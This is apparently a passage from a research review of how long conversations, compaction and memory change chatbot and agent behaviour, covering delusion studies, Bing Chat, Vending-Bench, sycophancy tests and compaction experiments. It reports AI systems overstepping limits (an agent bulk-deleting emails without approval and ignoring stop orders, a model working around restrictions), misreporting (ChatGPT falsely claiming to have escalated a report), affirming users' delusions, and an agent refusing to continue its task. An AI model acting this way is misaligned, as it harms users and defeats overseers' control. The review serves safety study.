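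The messages also differ. Lee's were written to test particular failures, and most contain an obvious warning sign, such as a plan to stop taking medication. Real users also send short or ambiguous messages, such as "Of course", in the middle of a delusional exchange. A model may respond well to an alarming request but continue the established tone when the latest message gives it no reason to stop. Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position depends heavily on the latest message is consistent with this.

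The scoring may add to the contrast. A safety score rises when a model takes more of four protective actions, while the self-harm measure records only whether a reply discourages self-harm. A reply that expresses concern and suggests seeing a doctor could therefore raise the safety score without counting as discouraging self-harm.

Running GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on both sets of conversations, with the same stretches at every depth and the same coders, would be the most direct way to settle the question. So far, the studies suggest that more history can make a model either safer or less safe, but they don't support a general rule about newer models.

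### Distress with and without delusions

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delusional content matters when the length of the conversation stays the same, which neither replay study could show. Its conversations were live rather than replayed. Another language model played 30 invented users, based on features of 40 reported cases, and talked to each of six models for 16 turns.

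Each user appeared in two versions. Both became more distressed on the same schedule and expressed thoughts of harm in the last four turns, but only one also held a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot was sentient. The delusional version's messages were about 7 to 10 words longer on average, and its final turns contained at least as many terms related to suicide and depression as the other version's. Neither the number of turns nor weaker warning signs can therefore explain why models intervened less in the delusional version.

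The smaller open models suggested getting help much less often to users with delusions than to users without them. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested it in 8 per cent of replies to users with delusions and 37 per cent of replies to users without them. Qwen3-30B suggested it at least once in 11 per cent of the delusional conversations and 37 per cent of the ordinary ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested getting help in nearly all their final replies in both versions of the conversations, and confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of turns.

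Claude Haiku even intervened earlier when the user was delusional, suggesting help in 67 per cent of its replies to the first mildly distressed message and in all its replies by turn 8. This result, from conversations whose history contained the model's own replies, supports the idea that some models treat delusional statements as evidence of risk.

The weaker models could recognise the user's distress but did not act on it. When Aquilina and colleagues asked each model to rate the distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88 per cent of the final delusional turns. Asking for this rating did not reduce how often they confirmed delusions. The only method that significantly reduced confirmations was having the model check for delusional beliefs and write itself advice on how to respond. The check was unreliable, however, since OLMo missed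 80 per cent of the delusional turns.

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that models build up "narrative debt", meaning that each time a model accepts a delusional premise, it becomes harder to intervene later. Longer runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer interventions in delusional conversations (−0.44) but with slightly more in the others (+0.26). Runs of emotional support correlated with fewer interventions in both, so support alone does not explain the difference.

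These correlations combine turns from six very different models. OLMo accepts many premises and rarely intervenes, while Claude does the opposite, so the pattern could appear even if earlier replies had no influence on later ones. Researchers could test for this influence directly with a replay, in which they freeze a conversation just before the crisis, rewrite the assistant's earlier replies so that they question the premise, and see whether the next reply improves. Aquilina and colleagues say frozen histories would be a stronger way to compare their prompting methods, because the simulated user in their live conversations reacted to each reply.

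### The programming interface and the chat product

Replay studies send their histories through an API, but most people use a chat product, which may add a system prompt, filters or other software. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton audit, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns with each model through both the API and the ChatGPT website, producing 56 conversations. A language model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into the website by hand. For the API, the researchers chose the model versions that OpenAI provides to reproduce the chat product.

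Results differed clearly between the API and the website, but the direction depended on the model. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse on the website. Researchers therefore cannot correct API results by assuming that the website is always safer. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5, but ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn.

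The models also differed in when they referred users to outside help. On the website, both did so about equally often over a whole conversation, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and peaked near the end. A test of only the first few messages would therefore have favoured ChatGPT-4o, and a test of only the last few would have favoured ChatGPT-5. Because the simulated users could react to each reply, the two models received different messages later on, which may explain part of the difference.

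The exact ratios are uncertain because each setting had 14 conversations. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for overall scores. The main results held whichever human grader's scores Kirgis and colleagues used, and also when they used GPT-5 as the grader.

In the same audit, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour through the API in August 2025. In October, on the same 14 scenarios and under the same model name, the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so the cause was probably an OpenAI update to ChatGPT-5 or its settings rather than a difference in procedure. If researchers had tested fresh contexts in August and long ones in October, they could have mistaken this update for an effect of history. Nicholls and colleagues avoided the problem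 by collecting all their replies on a single day.

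## Reports from deployed assistants and long-running agents

Deployed products provide material that experiments lack, such as weeks of conversation with one person or an agent working in somebody's real inbox. They also show when changed behaviour does harm. But a person who reports a change in behaviour has usually seen only one conversation, and several explanations tend to fit it.

### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

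In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within a week, the chatbot had claimed to be sentient, pleaded for help, and angrily ended chats after users questioned its answers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone its designers had not intended.

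Microsoft offered two explanations. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes adopted the tone of the user's questions. Confusion of this kind should grow with the number of earlier questions, whatever their subject. An adopted tone depends on what the user writes, so a hostile message could produce it even in a short chat, although Microsoft added that in practice it took a lot of prompting. (TechRadar merged the two and presented the change of tone as a result of the confusion.)

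The figure of 15 questions does not show that length caused either problem. Many early testers were looking for the chatbot's limits, and people trying to provoke it send many messages. A strange reply also gives a tester a reason to continue, and a few sessions lasted two hours. Long sessions would therefore contain more odd replies even if length had no effect. Marvin von Hagen had posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter, and in a later chat it referred to his post and called him a potential threat. The chatbot could search the web, so the post was probably in its input, and that search result alone could explain the reply.

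Microsoft soon limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply, and cleared the context at the end of each session. The fifth request therefore contained at most nine messages, apart from search results and standing instructions. According to the company's data, the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages, so the limit made little difference to most people. Its effects could not be used to identify the cause, because the limit removed the accumulated questions and any accumulated hostility at the same time.

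### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first expresses suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

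The same model would still mention the hotline in a new chat, so "degrade" is misleading if it suggests that the training wears off.

OpenAI has access to far more conversations than any outside researcher and gains little from publicising a defect, so its statement is good evidence that the problem exists. The statement doesn't show how large the problem is, because it gives no number of messages, failure rate or model version. It also doesn't establish that length is the cause, because a long conversation with a suicidal person also contains many sympathetic replies and much personal detail, which could be the cause instead.

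The same post reports that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. This figure is a single average, so it does not show whether responses also improved in long conversations. If most of the test conversations were short, the whole gain could have come from those.

OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that assess each reply and block it if it violates the safety training. When a harmful reply reaches a user after 300 messages, the model has produced it and the classifiers have failed to block it. OpenAI lists classifiers that underestimate severity as a separate weakness, so a rise in harmful replies late in conversations could partly reflect classifiers that work poorly on long exchanges.

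OpenAI was also working on a problem that a fresh context makes worse. If a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another, the model there has its usual safety behaviour but no sign that the person is at risk. In the replay by Nicholls and colleagues, two models became more protective once they had some history, which shows how useful that information can be.

### Allan Brooks and a million words

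In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Fortune (2025) reported that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks, which is roughly 14 hours a day.

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Existing software could therefore recognise much of the problem from the text, without access to the model's activations or Brooks's medical history.

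If the tools flag about the same share of messages from the first day as from the last, ChatGPT was flattering Brooks from the start and the long history made little difference. A rising share would suggest that the history changed ChatGPT's behaviour, but Brooks's own messages also became more extreme as his beliefs grew, and a fresh model might have responded just as badly to the later ones. Only replaying the later messages without the history could separate the effect of the history from the effect of the messages.

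Brooks's million-word transcript is also much longer than the model could process at once. It is at least 1.25 million tokens, so if the conversations ran on GPT-4o, no reply could take into account more than about a tenth of it. What ChatGPT wrote in the first week could affect its replies in the third only if later messages repeated it or the product had stored it as a memory.

Near the end, Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him and told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function. This exchange is weak evidence about long contexts, since models also invent product features in new chats. Adler recommends giving the assistant an up-to-date list of what it can do, which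 should help in conversations of any length.

Fortune, citing reporting by the New York Times, says that Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini. Gemini had not taken part in the previous weeks of conversation, so this resembles a fresh-context test. But Gemini is also a different model, and Brooks may have described his ideas to it more sceptically than he had to ChatGPT. A new ChatGPT conversation with memory turned off would have been a better comparison.

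The case shows that a deployed assistant can sustain a delusion for weeks, but not how often this happens, because Adler obtained the transcript after a newspaper had profiled Brooks for the harm he suffered. People who have long conversations with ChatGPT and come to no harm have no reason to send the transcripts to a journalist. The transcripts behind *DelusionEval* also come from people who reported harm, so they add cases but can't be used to estimate how common such delusions are.

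### A vending machine in simulation

Agents fill a context window much faster than most users do, so it is easier to check whether breakdowns occur when the window is full. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated business. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for a vending machine, orders goods by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to restock. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually uses about 25 million tokens. At each step the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it can save notes and look them up later.

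Each of nine models ran the business five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the highest average net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it sold nothing in at least one run, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. The table gives the average day each model stopped selling and the average day its context window filled up.

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Window full (day) | Difference |
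|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

The correlation between the two dates is 0.17, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input cannot be the only reason for the breakdowns. But the low figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even this higher correlation would not show that a full window causes failure. A model that uses few tokens per simulated day fills its window later and also gets through more days before it runs out of messages, so both dates move together.

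The individual dates are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window was full. A full window was therefore neither necessary for a breakdown nor quickly followed by one. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows, but it also declined over time with a window of only 10,000 tokens. The effect of window size remains uncertain because each size was tested in only five runs, and results differed widely between runs.

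The paper's abstract goes further and suggests that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits, but the dates cannot support this. Once the window is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so a failure after that point is what we would expect if the agent had lost something it needed.

In the logs of individual runs, the cause appears to be different. The agent reads the expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumes that the goods have arrived as soon as that day begins. It orders a restock in the morning and gets an error because the delivery comes later in the day. A person would check again in the afternoon, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as a crime, and tried to report it to the FBI. It then refused each automatic prompt to continue.

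The misread date is a mistake about recent information and does not require a long context. The agent's inability to recover is more plausibly an effect of accumulated context, because its window must have contained more and more of its own announcements that the business was dead. This fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues produced with planted errors, but Backlund and Petersson did not test for it by replacing those announcements with ordinary messages. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. More than 800 messages after declaring failure, it returned to an email it had already read, worked out from the date that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock, and resumed sales.

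### A simulated year with newer models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer and harder version of the test, in which the business runs for a year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of deterioration. In the first version of the benchmark, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days.

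Part of this progress may come from the better tools and clearer scoring, so comparing the two versions does not show how much the models themselves improved. But the best models complete the new runs, which are up to three times as long as the original ones, so an agent does not have to break down after a certain number of messages.

An agent can run for a year without drifting and still perform poorly, for example by accepting high supplier prices and losing money every month. Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times the leading score. Andon Labs attributes the differences between models partly to how well they find cheap suppliers and negotiate.

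### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini at home. She told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. It began deleting emails in bulk, and she could not stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the size of the inbox triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

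The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, as Yue explains in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This makes her explanation plausible, since the small inbox presumably never filled the window, but the comparison is only partial because the real inbox also had different contents. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she said she might have missed one. Such an instruction could have encouraged the agent to act without approval.

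A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent kept running commands after Yue told it to stop. In the screenshots that Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it a minute later not to do that, and ordered it to stop twice more by 6:03. By her account, the compaction had already happened, so it cannot have removed these messages. The software may have held them back until the current series of commands had finished, in which case the model never received them. If the model did receive them, it continued despite a clear and recent order, which would be a much more serious failure than forgetting.

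The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction, and apologised. This does not prove that the instruction was still in its input during the deletions, because Yue's complaints could have put the rule back into the context, and a model can write a convincing apology from a complaint alone. The agent also wrote that it had saved the rule to memory for future sessions.

Reports differ on how much email was deleted. Goldman (2026), a Fortune reporter, wrote that the agents deleted Yue's entire inbox, and Gizmodo gave the same account. Windows Central reported that hundreds of emails were deleted, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them. A command in the screenshots refers to a list of emails to keep, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration. All these accounts rely on Yue's own posts, so having several of them doesn't strengthen the evidence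 that compaction was responsible.

### Instructions in very long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. Two months earlier, the model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed, including working around restrictions to pursue its task. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added monitoring and further training, and then restored limited access.

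OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that some alignment failures in long runs occur because the model forgets its instructions rather than because its goals change. The result is consistent with the training results in *Found in Conversation*. OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the improvement and the length at which forgetting begins are unknown.

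In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace. The model submitted them on GitHub, as described in the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on. It may have lost track of OpenAI's instruction. It may just as easily have had both instructions in its input and followed the wrong one, which can also happen in a short context.

Long runs also produce more failures because they contain more actions. OpenAI similarly writes that persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent in 100 steps and over 99 per cent in 5,000, even though the agent behaves no worse at the end than at the beginning. A higher number of failures in longer runs is therefore evidence of drift only if the rate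 per step rises too.

This also helps explain why the earlier tests missed the failures. A 100-step test would usually contain none, even if the agent behaved exactly as it did in real use. OpenAI therefore recommends tests as long as real runs. It found that progress on the tests it built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in real use.

An agent called Luna manages human employees for Andon Labs at a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The policy stayed in storage but was not in the model's input. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after lab staff prompted it to search its memory for existing policies, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out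 the dismissal.

Forgetting may be only part of the explanation. In July, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue. An agent whose training made it lenient would react this way even with the policy in its input. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario on seven models. This is a good way to look for such leniency because each model receives the same facts without months of shop history.

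### From cases to rates and causes

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Santa Clara University. A failure that affected one user in a million each week would therefore produce about 800 weekly cases. Journalists could find plenty of cases to report whether the true rate was one in a million or one in ten thousand, so the number of published stories is very weak evidence of the rate.

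The difference in failure rates between long and short chats also depends on whether failures are counted per chat or per message. On Bing, chats with 50 or more messages made up 1 per cent of the total. If such chats produced 30 per cent of all reported failures, a long chat would be about 42 times as likely to contain a failure as a shorter one. If long chats also had ten times as many messages on average, the risk per message would be only about four times as high. Microsoft published the share of long chats but not their share of failures, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for Bing.

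The companies have the logs, but Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that they are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. User complaints are a poor substitute for the logs. When Brooks reported severe psychological harm to OpenAI's support team, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. After he objected, he received a general message about incorrect answers. Statistics compiled from such exchanges could easily have counted his case as a question about settings.

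A company could test whether the history is responsible by running a replay study on a random sample of messages from late in long conversations. Unlike the transcripts in *DelusionEval*, this sample would include messages from long conversations that never make the news, such as those of novelists and programmers.

Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs as well as text. When OpenAI reran some of its incidents to test the new monitoring, it noted that the agent might not attempt the same action again, partly because of randomness and partly because the company could not perfectly reconstruct the original environment.

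Users have even less information, since they normally see the conversation but not the system prompt, the stored memories or any summary that has replaced older messages. Yue's screenshots show the agent's commands and her attempts to stop it, but not the summary the model was working from, so readers can't check whether it included her instruction.

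## Ways of managing accumulated context and what they change

Users and developers mostly counteract drift by changing the text that a model receives, although activation capping changes the model's computation instead. Deleting text can remove the cause of drift, but it may also remove decisions, facts and warnings that the model still needs.

### Starting again

A restart removes all accumulated context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users restart with the command /clear. Anthropic recommends this when users switch to unrelated work, because the old conversation takes up space needed for the next task's files and adds to the cost of every message.

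A new session lacks everything the old one established. An agent that has spent an hour tracing a fault to one line of code will have to trace it again unless somebody writes the result down. Users can carry the important points over in a short brief. Laban and colleagues' experiments suggest this works, since GPT-4o did better with a complete list of requirements at the start of a conversation than at the end of one. A brief can also carry over mistakes, for instance if the user copies in a wrong conclusion the assistant reached earlier.

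Claude Code can also hand part of a task, such as a large amount of reading, to a subagent with its own fresh context window. Only the subagent's summary and a few details about the run return to the main conversation.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective method: the server uses a fixed rule to clear old tool results or old reasoning before the text reaches the model. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested a similar rule that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces older results with a placeholder. Combined with ordinary summaries, this rule hardly changed how well agents replicated research papers. Clearing tool results leaves the user's instructions in place, along with any mistakes in the assistant's replies.

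### Compaction, step by step

Anthropic's *Compaction*, as it stood in May 2026, describes in four steps how the server replaces older messages with a summary.

1. The server detects that the input has passed a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The server puts the summary in a special block.
4. The model continues from this block, and the server drops everything before it from later requests.

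Suppose a user tells an agent, "Write reminders to customers with overdue invoices. Don't send any until I've read them." The agent looks up invoices and past emails and starts writing. When the input reaches the threshold, it produces this summary:

> The task is to prepare reminders for customers with overdue invoices. 25 of the 60 reminders are written and saved as drafts. The next step is to write the other 35 and complete the task.

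The user's rule took up about ten of the 150,000 tokens, and the summary left it out. When the user types "continue", the agent writes the other 35 reminders and sends all 60, which is a sensible way to complete the task the summary describes.

Everything in this summary is true, so neither the model nor a person who reads only the summary can tell that anything is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) lists this undetectable loss among the method's basic limits, along with its dependence on what the summariser treats as important. The agent cannot recover the rule by reasoning further because discarded information does not reach the model in later steps, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

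Anthropic's default summary prompt in May asked for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and did not mention the user's rules. Developers can replace it with their own prompt, and Anthropic's current documentation, *Compaction overview*, suggests doing so when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. *Compaction overview* also describes an option to keep recent turns word for word, which would protect a rule given in the last few messages but not one given in the first.

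OpenAI offers compaction too, but its server returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so a developer has to test the model's behaviour to find out whether a rule has survived. The description of a tool added during the conversation survives automatic compaction, but a developer who triggers compaction by hand has to supply it again.

### How often rules disappear

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment modelled on the case of Summer Yue's deleted emails. An agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails to delete, but not act until the user told it to. At 100,000 tokens the software compacted the context, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

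The message telling the agent to continue also came only after compaction, so it may explain some of this increase. Comparing sessions by whether the summary kept the rule is more informative. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37 per cent), but in only 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent).

When the researchers restated the rule right after compaction, using the same summaries, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Changes like this may explain why the reminder did not prevent every deletion.

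In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added 15 rules to long conversations, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. Compaction preserved 17 per cent of the rules on average. Most of the summarisers were open models. The one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, preserved between 7 and 98 per cent, depending on the kind of conversation.

The lowest figures come from chats that the researchers made by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. The rule began with "For the rest of this session", but a summariser might still reasonably treat an instruction from the first of 128 conversations as out of date. The researchers avoided this problem in another test by using 126 rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks. No method preserved more than 29 per cent of them.

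Longer conversations lose more rules because the summary hardly grows with them. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summary length hardly depended on input length in four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. In one set of tool-using sessions, Wang and colleagues measured retention of about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the context grew to 100,000. Compacting earlier might therefore preserve more rules each time, but it also means compacting more often.

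Salle and colleagues studied repeated compaction in stronger models. Their agents had to rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no implementation derived from the original. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary, two from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

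Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they probably wrote most of the later summaries. Their larger share may explain part of the rise from one missing rule to nearly three. The rest occurs because each new summary is based on the previous one and cannot restore a rule that is already gone.

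In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of a rule does not prove that compaction caused a later violation. Salle and colleagues suggest that violations could instead cause rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

Task scores hardly reflect these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The models could reread their work in saved files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The choice of summariser mattered more for GPT-5.4, whose score for replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries. Claude Opus 4.6's score did not clearly change.

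Results were better in 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, where 81 per cent of 269 constraints survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of those on what to leave alone.

This is far above the 29 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured for natural rules. A small part of the gap arises because Salle and colleagues included requirements for what to build, which made up about a third of their constraints. Without those, the survival rate is still about 74 per cent. The sessions also involved different models and summary prompts, and programmers may have stated some rules shortly before compaction.

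### Keeping rules out of the summary

Storing the rules separately is more dependable, because the summariser cannot drop them. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word and places the summary after it, followed by the agent's latest action and its result. In the invoice example, this would preserve the rule about sending, because the user gave it in the first message, but it would not preserve a rule given in the fortieth message.

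Wang and colleagues used a small model to read every user message and copy any rules into a list, which the software added after the summary. The list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, the share of replies that followed the rules rose from about 54 per cent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 per cent. The list could cause trouble when a user withdraws a rule, because the method has no step for removing entries.

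Claude Code users can write their rules in a file called CLAUDE.md. After compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, the software reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, along with up to five recently modified files that the agent has read or edited. Rules that apply only to certain folders or file types enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, so the summary replaces them too, and they return only when the agent next opens such a file.

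### New chats with old information

Files like CLAUDE.md also affect new sessions. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, but the software loads the user's instruction files and the agent's own notes before the first message. The agent writes these notes during earlier sessions, for example about the user's preferences or how to fix a recurring error. Note-taking is on by default, and the software loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes into every new session.

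A new session that loads notes from earlier ones is not strictly a fresh context. If the agent once noted that a failing test was harmless, it will receive that claim in every later session, without the evidence that led to it. Users can read, edit and delete the notes or turn the feature off. Anyone who wants to compare a long session with a fresh one should first delete the notes or turn the feature off.

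Similarly, chat products with cross-chat memory may insert a profile of the user's work, interests and personality into the model's context, condensed from months of conversation. The profile is much shorter than those conversations, so it should have little effect if the amount of text were what mattered.

### Stored profiles and real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with conversations from real users. They asked 38 American students to spend two weeks asking a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini anything they would normally ask an AI model. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens.

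The study distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy, or excessive deference to the user. *Agreement* means telling users they did nothing wrong when they did. *Mirroring*, which the study calls perspective sycophancy, means presenting a subject from the user's point of view. A model can do one without the other, for instance by describing a tax policy from a conservative user's perspective without praising the user.

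To measure agreement, the researchers adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had behaved badly. Five models answered each story with no context, with a student's conversation, or with a profile condensed from that conversation. A judge model counted a reply as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5 per cent of cases.

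| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the conversation | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three models, a short profile of the user had a much larger effect than the full conversation. However, only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Giving the model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help separate the two effects. The result still applies to products that combine a profile with such an instruction.

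The researchers also included a control that many studies of long contexts lack, filling the context with artificially generated conversations that were as long as each student's but unrelated to the student. Agreement still rose by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Jain says in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that this suggests length may sometimes matter more than content.

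The control does not completely isolate length, because the artificial conversations also contained many helpful assistant replies that a model could imitate. Llama's result is less certain than Gemini's because the researchers excluded 55 per cent of its artificial contexts, where it answered with nonsense.

To measure mirroring, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. Each student compared replies written with and without their conversation in the context, shown in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own political views. The conversation alone made no significant difference, but ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points when the model could accurately infer the student's views. To check this accuracy, the researchers asked the model to describe the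 student's views and had the student rate the description.

Mirroring therefore seems to depend on particular content, while agreement can increase even when the context contains nothing about the user. The evidence on mirroring is less direct, because the researchers could not randomly assign which students' views a model could infer. Students who reveal their politics to a chatbot may hold stronger views and rate political texts differently.

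### Carrying warnings forward

A model can also have too little history, as when a suicidal user, or one who has threatened someone else, opens a new chat. Suppose a user writes in one chat that they want to hurt a former colleague, and the next day asks in a new chat how to find out where somebody lives. A model that sees only the new chat will probably answer, because the question is ordinary on its own.

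OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy introduced in May. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT receives these summaries in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them as general memory or to personalise replies.

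OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognise risks that become clear only as a conversation goes on. The company then measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply in difficult test conversations.

| Test | Improvement for suicide and self-harm | Improvement for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before the update or say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. If the model had given the intended reply in 40 per cent of cases, a 50 per cent improvement could bring that to either 60 or 90 per cent. The figures cover the whole update, so they do not show how much the summaries contributed. In a single long conversation, the earlier messages may still be in the input, so the new training is the more likely cause of the gain.

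In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could make the assistant refuse harmless requests, and the user might not know why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, but this average could hide worse replies for a few users whose summaries were wrong.

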